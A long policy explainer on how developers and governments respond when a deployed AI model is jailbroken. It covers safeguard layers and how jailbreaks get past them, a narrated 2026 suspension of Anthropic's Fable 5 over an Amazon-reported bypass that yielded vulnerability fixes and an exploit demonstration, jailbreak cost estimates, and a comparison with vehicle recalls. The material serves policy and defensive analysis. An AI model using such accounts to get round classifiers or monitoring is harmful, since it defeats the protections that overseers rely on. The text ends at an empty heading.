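# Proportionate responses when a deployed AI model is found exploitable

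## Jailbreaks, safeguards and recalls: the basic terms

When someone finds a way past the safeguards of an AI model already in public use, the company that runs it has to decide how to respond, and sometimes a government decides for the company. The finding may come from a hired tester, an outside security researcher or a business partner. The danger may be grave or almost nonexistent, and at first nobody can be sure which. Meanwhile, as many as hundreds of millions of people may still be using the model.

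A way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent is usually called a jailbreak. Responses fall into three groups. A partial mitigation changes the safeguards but leaves the model available to everyone, such as retraining a filter to catch the reported technique. A targeted restriction limits particular users, functions, uses or volumes while the rest of the service continues. For instance, the developer might require proof of identity from anyone using the model for security work. A full withdrawal ends all access to the model, temporarily or permanently. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a short policy paper from a Washington think tank, covers nearly the same range, from patching a single jailbreak through identity checks to cutting off the public. The prominent example of a full withdrawal is Anthropic's suspension of its models Claude Fable 5 and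 Claude Mythos 5 after a US government order of 12 June 2026.

All of these choices are available because Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers its provider controls, so the provider can change it or switch it off after release. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters. The developer can stop distributing new copies and publish a safer version, but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

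### The layers around a hosted model

Developers of the most capable models layer several safeguards. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The results are good but far from complete. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

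Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check the requests sent to a model and the outputs it produces, and block those they judge harmful. Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages, according to SC Media. The first screens the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text) for signs of misuse, and the second applies a further classifier. Because these systems run separately from the model, persuading the model to answer after it has refused does not switch them off. Anthropic made that point to SecurityWeek when a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5. A screenshot of a model answering after it first refused may therefore show only that the model's own refusal failed.

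When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, called a fallback, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, but the fallback model is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that in early data at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback.

Access controls determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak, where access depends on identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations, as The Next Web reported.

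Monitoring comes last, after the model has answered. It cannot stop the first harmful reply, but it can show the developer that someone is using a jailbreak and give the developer grounds to shut the attack down. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. It also has the model grade its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each response, that prompts Claude to state whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request and how urgently a human should look at it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another automated system, so they do not account for misuse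 that both systems miss.

### The safety margin and who pays for it

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and a developer who wants fewer misses usually has to accept more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

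The effect is easiest to see in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking the new model "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the answer is harmless and appears in school textbooks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests indicated the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. It adds that people with that aim know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that the classifier could not yet tell the two apart precisely enough. Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which makes it harder for disguised requests to get through but also blocks many innocent ones.

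The fallbacks affected students, clinicians and people asking about lab results or symptoms. The 95% figure for sessions without fallback hides this because it averages over all users, and a biologist meets the filter far more often than a novelist does. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its own testing biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Outside evaluators were affected too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted their test prompts. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

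In cybersecurity the margin has a more exact description, because Anthropic has published the four categories into which its classifiers sort requests:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day and so do criminals. Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
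- Low-risk dual use, such as finding software flaws that other models and tools already find. Anthropic would rather allow most of this, but blocks a large fraction. Much of the safety margin lies here.
- Benign use, such as debugging and installing patches. Any block here is a false alarm.

### How far a jailbreak reaches

A jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Suppose a user needs a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to find a software flaw, but several other public models find the same flaw without one. The safeguards failed because they should have blocked the request, but the attacker gained almost nothing. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, an intrusion into the safety margin.

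A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one or a few of the behaviours that the safeguards exist to stop. Anthropic considers most of these to be of low to moderate severity, because an attacker who needs many different steps gets help with only some of them. But a single output could be enough to cause serious harm if it revealed a previously unknown, critical flaw in very widely used software, and Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher score for that reason.

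A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviours, but writers disagree about how wide the range must be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks. CNAS considers whether the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. It cites an early ChatGPT prompt that unblocked cyber offence, weapons and prohibited sexual content. A technique that worked on more than three quarters of cyber requests but no biology requests would meet FAR.AI's definition, while CNAS would place it in the middle of its scale for breadth. The meaning of a company's claim that no one has found a universal jailbreak of its model therefore depends on which definition the company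 is using.

It also matters who judges how serious a jailbreak is. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the US government had clearly taken the matter more seriously.

### Why "someone jailbroke it" is not yet an answer

No leading developer promises a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5, and again afterwards, that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. OpenAI treats jailbreak reports as routine maintenance. It reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again.

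Developers have an interest in saying so, because it lowers the standard the public will hold them to, but outsiders with no product to defend have come to the same view. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined. CNAS gives a technical reason, which is that a model learns from examples where the boundary lies between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. Better examples sharpen the boundary, but no finite set gets it right everywhere, and an attacker needs only one place where it is wrong. CNAS also describes Anthropic's best defensive result, published in January 2026, in which more than 1,700 hours of attack testing produced no universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrower ones.

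Models differ in how much effort an attacker needs to jailbreak them. UK AISI measured a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. It needed $58 to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and $24 in the cyber domain alone. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that these results do not certify any model as secure, because it tried only a representative set of attacks and a skilled human would do better than its tools.

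If every model has some jailbreak, finding one is not enough for a developer or a government to decide which of the three responses to choose. A rule that required withdrawal each time would take every model off the market. A particular jailbreak may still be intolerable, depending on what it lets an attacker do that other tools do not and on how many people can use it.

### What a vehicle recall is

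The term "recall" has caused some confusion in the debate over AI. American law has long used recalls to deal with dangerous products already in public hands. In vehicle law, a recall is the formal process of declaring a defect, notifying owners and fixing the defect free of charge.

A vehicle recall begins with a decision that the vehicle has a safety-related defect, meaning one that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, can make that decision and order a recall, but manufacturers make most of these decisions before the agency is involved, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* (2017). The manufacturer must then write to the owners. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, the letter must clearly describe the defect, evaluate the risk, explain how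 to get the remedy and give the earliest date it will be available. The remedy can be a repair, a replacement or a refund less depreciation, and the U.S. Code lets the manufacturer choose.

Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a recall order must require the manufacturer to notify owners of the defect and remedy it. It does not require anyone to take the car away. Owners often have to wait for parts, and they keep the car in the meantime. If the wait is long, NHTSA has the manufacturer send an interim letter about what owners can do to reduce the risk. The law is stricter about vehicles that have not yet reached a buyer. Once a dealer has notice of the defect, it may not deliver a new car until someone has fixed it, and rental companies face a similar ban.

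In everyday speech, recalling a product means pulling it from use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* used the word that way on 12 June when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That day's suspension was not a recall in the vehicle sense, because customers lost the product and got no remedy. The improved classifier that Anthropic added before it restored access was closer to a vehicle recall, since it was a free repair for every user. The distinction affects how to read recall figures. NHTSA had counted more than 390 million recalled vehicles by 2017, and a reader who took the word in its everyday sense would wrongly conclude that governments routinely take products away from millions of people over a defect, rather than requiring a repair.

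Vehicle recalls and responses to jailbreaks both involve a product already in wide use, a hazard whose seriousness the maker and the authorities may dispute, and a remedy with substantial drawbacks, whether repair costs or blocked harmless requests. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that vehicle failures are mostly accidental, while jailbreaks happen because people look for them. NHTSA's examples of safety defects include steering components that break suddenly, accelerators that stick and wheels that crack. The agency can roughly estimate how often such a part will fail by comparing the number of complaints with the number of vehicles built and their years on the road. For jailbreaks, a low count of past incidents is much weaker evidence of safety, because people are trying to cause the next one. A technique that one researcher knows today may be on a public forum next week, and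 FAR.AI expects an attacker whom one model refuses to try several others.

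## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By about 10 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it had taken both offline for every customer, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. In between, the company and the government disagreed sharply about how serious one reported jailbreak was, and neither has published enough for an outsider to tell who was right.

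### Before the release

Anthropic and the US administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to a US business before.

Anthropic and the administration also quarrelled over access to Mythos. In April Anthropic had given an earlier version to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction that draws partly on Washington Post reporting, reports that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. It says officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean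 telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before it imposed them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. Officials therefore already had export controls in mind when they received the jailbreak report.

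Anthropic says it worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government approved the deployment. One administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said so publicly. CNAS notes that Anthropic's model card, its published technical document on Fable 5, describes a jailbreak that UK AISI developed within hours for single exchanges and extended within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

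### The Amazon report

In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that it is less clear why Amazon was testing the safeguards or which day it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the company was harmed, so it was unlikely to invent or exaggerate a complaint.

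Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They said Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico story by Cai and Haslett (2026), cites a person who said Amazon was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

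Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received one potential jailbreak. These statements are compatible if the other companies were passing on the same worry, but nobody has said publicly what those companies reported.

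Soon after the launch, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly announced that Fable 5 had been jailbroken. This claim is often confused with Amazon's. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that reports from Amazon and another researcher had alarmed the administration. But neither side's main account of the order relies on a second researcher. The administration's spokesman on the matter described a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, which fits Amazon but not a pseudonymous poster on social media. Anthropic's chronology mentions only the Amazon report. Evidence for or against Pliny's screenshots therefore has no bearing on whether the Amazon finding justified the order.

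### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning the question had reached senior White House officials. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other officials to discuss the model, according to Cai and Haslett. A White House official told them that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* goes a little further, reporting that the NSA concluded that someone could remove the guardrails. The NSA has not described what it checked.

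Accounts of what happened next differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Officials told Politico that they had trouble reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to the company said that the first request for him came around noon, that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not specify.

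Amodei took part in three calls with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a jailbreak that removed all the guardrails. Anthropic also told officials that the technique was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded.

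Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the requirement covered foreign employees of Anthropic working in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He relied on export-control powers that the Commerce Department had never used in this way, and lawyers immediately questioned the legal basis.

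Lutnick's letter named a kind of risk without giving facts to show that it was present, so press reports that seem to disagree about whether he gave a reason can both be right. Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), also working from a copy, reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

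The order also covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards does not fully explain the order's scope. Worry about who those partners were would explain it better. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor, citing one unnamed person, that the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

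### Why everyone lost access

The order left US citizens free to use both models, but it led Anthropic to switch them off for all customers. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's other models kept running.

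Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few customers whose staff it could vouch for, and two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return on roughly those terms. But on the evening of 12 June it had a few hours at most, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. The suspension was also what officials had been asking for since early afternoon.

### Two accounts of the same calls

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was formerly his AI and crypto czar, gave the administration's version in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. As Tom's Hardware summarised it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 users from accessing the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. The government then issued the controls "reluctantly"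 and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", which he thought contradicted everything the company had said about itself. He denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, and said the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve.

Anthropic had published its own account the night before, calling the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It also said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models could find them without a bypass.

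"Verbal evidence" describes what the government provided, not everything Anthropic knew. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and it had already shown the Amazon paper to an outside expert. Anthropic's complaint was that officials had not put their own case in writing.

The main charge is that Amodei refused to fix the problem, but the two sides' accounts differ less than they first appear to. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company did not refuse to resolve it. Yet people on Anthropic's side also say it spent the calls arguing that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could match its results, and that it did not demonstrate a flaw in the safeguards.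 A company that believed this would have little reason to offer an emergency fix. Anthropic probably disputed the severity and officials probably took that as a refusal, though outsiders can't be sure without a record of the calls.

Sacks and the Anthropic source also differ on what the government demanded. Sacks said Anthropic could either fix the model or withdraw it, while the Anthropic source said the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes. If that deadline is accurate, Anthropic could not have fixed the model in time, because its eventual repair was a new safety classifier that it trained during the following two weeks of work. The most it could have offered on the Friday was to pause access while it worked on a fix. The source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

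The dispute rests on a disagreement about what makes a jailbreak dangerous. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Anyone who holds that view would see Fable 5's safeguards as the only barrier between the public and Mythos, and would be alarmed by any proven way around them, whatever it was first used to obtain. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what people had actually obtained with it. The evidence that emerged over the next two weeks mostly concerns what they obtained, and much less whether a more determined attacker could have got further with the same method.

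### What an outside reader of the report found

Before the order, Anthropic privately sent the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She has served on US government advisory bodies on cybersecurity and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper.

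By Moussouris's account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, Anthropic's less powerful line, on open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers still got fixes for the flaws. They then turned the output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Opus did not refuse, a model already on general sale did the same work without a jailbreak.

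She concluded that none of this should have led to export controls. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a model that could not help with this would be worse at defence. She also did not accept that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. This is hard to reconcile with her own description, since Fable 5's safeguards were set to refuse a request and the researchers got the substance of it anyway. On the other side, Kahn points out that the model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

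Moussouris is well qualified to assess the paper, but Anthropic chose her. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her involvement did not help with the White House, where some saw her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. No expert chosen by the government, or jointly by both sides, has published an assessment of the paper.

### The security experts' letter

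On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, addressed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. The letter had more than 40 signatures by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than 100 by the time SecurityWeek published *Cybersecurity Executives Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*. Signatories included Moussouris, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy, computer scientist Paul Vixie and security staff from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe.

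The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. It argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". According to SC Media, the signatories said that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. They also thought it dangerous to take good tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

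The signatories use these systems professionally, so their judgement of what other models can do deserves weight. Their judgement of the Amazon report deserves much less, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read it. The letter also goes further than Anthropic, which maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and restricts access to it for that reason.

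Stamos told Axios that the White House appeared to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. Such a demonstration can serve as a blueprint for an attack, and it also helps a security team see what it has to defend. He said that turning one into a fully autonomous attack required Mythos 5 or its predecessor, and that Amazon was not claiming to have got Fable 5 to find every bug in a large system such as the Linux kernel.

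### Two weeks of talks

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington that Sunday and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would also include a framework for judging future jailbreaks.

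Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The organisations that regained access were US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

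Fable 5 remained under the original order, so it stayed suspended longer than Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This was presumably because the government could identify the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic published the results of its review of the Amazon report. It had checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done.

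The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

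Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, so if the result holds, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing on these tasks beyond what a model already on sale could provide. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, not an exploit demonstration. The omission matters because Anthropic's own scheme lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. Its description of the jailbreak as minor therefore depends heavily on the finding that weaker models could do the same.

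Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while preparing to go public, and it wanted the order lifted. The company named the models but did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter had said much the same about other models two weeks earlier, which gives the result some support. But the tests cover only the tasks in the Amazon report, so they cannot show what the technique would have produced on harder ones.

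Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Even if Anthropic's paraphrase is accurate, it describes the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have the hole that Amazon found.

### The return of Fable 5

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against the reported technique, which led to more false alarms in ordinary coding. Anthropic had also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these security commitments as the condition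 for the decision. Anthropic had also begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the large cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

### What remains unpublished

The Amazon report is not public. Outsiders know roughly what it contains from Anthropic and Moussouris, who both thought the order was wrong. They do not know how often the technique worked, how hard the planted flaws were to find, or whether the researchers tried to get something more dangerous and failed.

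The government's own assessment is also missing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that. If CAISI did assess the risk before 12 June, its assessment would be the most useful document in the case, particularly since Anthropic says CAISI thinks highly of the original safeguards.

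No one has stated the standard for lifting the order. Sacks had said a patch would be enough, while officials in the talks reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so the government evidently accepted imperfect safeguards. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he referred only to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say whether the classifier had reduced those risks, whether the commitments had outweighed them, or whether a second look had shown that they were always small. Another developer facing a similar jailbreak could train an equally good classifier and still not know whether it would be enough to get an order lifted.

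## How a vehicle defect becomes a recall

Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, a carmaker in a dispute with NHTSA can look up the legal test it has to meet. It can also read the agency's evidence and reply to it before the agency may order a recall. This process is slow, and NHTSA rarely takes it as far as an order.

### What the law requires

The main rules are in Title 49 of the US Code. Section 30102 defines the terms, and sections 30118 to 30120 cover decisions, notices to owners and remedies. The definition of a defect is broad and somewhat circular, since it includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". It is narrowed by the requirement that the defect relate to safety, which means it must create an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury when a crash happens. A steering linkage that can come apart creates the first kind of risk, and an air bag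 that fails to inflate creates the second. NHTSA tells owners that faulty radios, poor paint and engines that burn too much oil do not count. The statute does not define "unreasonable", so the courts have had to work out what it means.

The manufacturer has the first duty to act. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a company that identifies a safety-related defect must report and remedy it, even if the agency has not noticed it. Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations, the company must report the defect within five working days of determining that it exists. It must then notify owners within a reasonable time and offer a repair, replacement or refund.

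Under the five-day rule, the clock starts only when the company reaches a conclusion it would rather avoid, so a manufacturer with a worrying test result can delay the deadline by running more tests. NHTSA can open an inquiry into whether a company reported late, called a timeliness query, and it has imposed a consent order on Hyundai and Kia over late recalls. But it opened only one timeliness query between 2018 and the spring of 2023, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

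### Complaints, early-warning data and screening

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. In *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh contrast it with the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve riskier medical products before companies can sell them. NHTSA has to find defects in products that people already use, so it depends on reports of problems.

Most of these reports come from owners. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* show about 76,000 complaints in the year to March 2026. Under a law Congress passed in 2000, manufacturers also send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter, including counts of warranty claims, property-damage claims and customer complaints, and details of deaths and injuries blamed on a defect. Most also send field reports, in which company staff describe failures they have seen. If a manufacturer recalls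 a similar vehicle abroad, it must tell NHTSA within five working days. Investigators also use police reports, lawsuits, news stories and tips from whistleblowers.

Screeners first discard anything unrelated to vehicle safety. For the rest, they consider how badly the problem could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice it in time and how often it happens, and they plot the answers on a risk matrix. The director of the defects office then decides whether to open an investigation. NHTSA sets no minimum number of complaints for opening one. In November 2026 it opened an investigation after five reports that the chest clips on a child car seat had broken into small pieces. In at least one case a child had put a piece in their mouth.

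Screening has no overall deadline, but anyone can force a decision by filing a petition. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial. The agency sometimes takes much longer, and it took 695 days to deny one petition it received in April 2018.

### Two rounds of investigation

The first formal stage is usually a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical information and its records of complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims, part sales and design changes. The manufacturer can also present its own arguments. Investigators then assess whether the evidence supports a finding of unreasonable risk.

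Many cases end at this stage, for different reasons. According to the 2023 audit, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of electrical faults in Freightliner trucks because there had been only one report since 2010 and no crashes. It closed another, on cracked seat-belt guides in Jeep and Dodge vehicles, because occupants could notice the problem, failures were declining and nobody had been hurt. After Isuzu issued repair instructions and notified owners, NHTSA ended an investigation of Isuzu trucks that moved when drivers tried to stop them. It also closed a case after Ford recalled pickup trucks whose tailgates opened on the road, but then opened a recall query to check whether Ford's remedy was adequate and covered enough vehicles.

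If NHTSA needs more evidence, it moves to an engineering analysis. Investigators can inspect and test parts, survey owners and ask other manufacturers for data on comparable vehicles. They are still deciding whether the risk is unreasonable, but usually with much better evidence. This stage can also end with a recall or with no action.

Both stages have tended to run far past their targets. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that 26 of the 27 investigations it examined from 2018 and 2019 had missed their targets. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives the current, longer targets.

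| Type of investigation | Target at the time of the audit | Average days open, 2018–19 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | 120 days | 339 | 175 (one case) | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 (one case) | 18 months |

These averages understate how long the investigations took, because 11 of the 27 older ones and four of the eight from 2021 were still open when the auditors counted. NHTSA staff blamed the delays on a large volume of correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. They also said leadership needed time to word petition denials tactfully.

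NHTSA told the auditors that it had revised its goals. The current target for a preliminary evaluation is twice as long as the old one, and the 2018–19 average would still exceed it by about a year. The agency's better argument was that it does not wait for an investigation to close before getting a defect fixed. It sometimes keeps a case open after a recall to supervise the repair. The time a case stayed open therefore overstates how long drivers went without a remedy, though the audit does not show by how much.

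### From recall request to court

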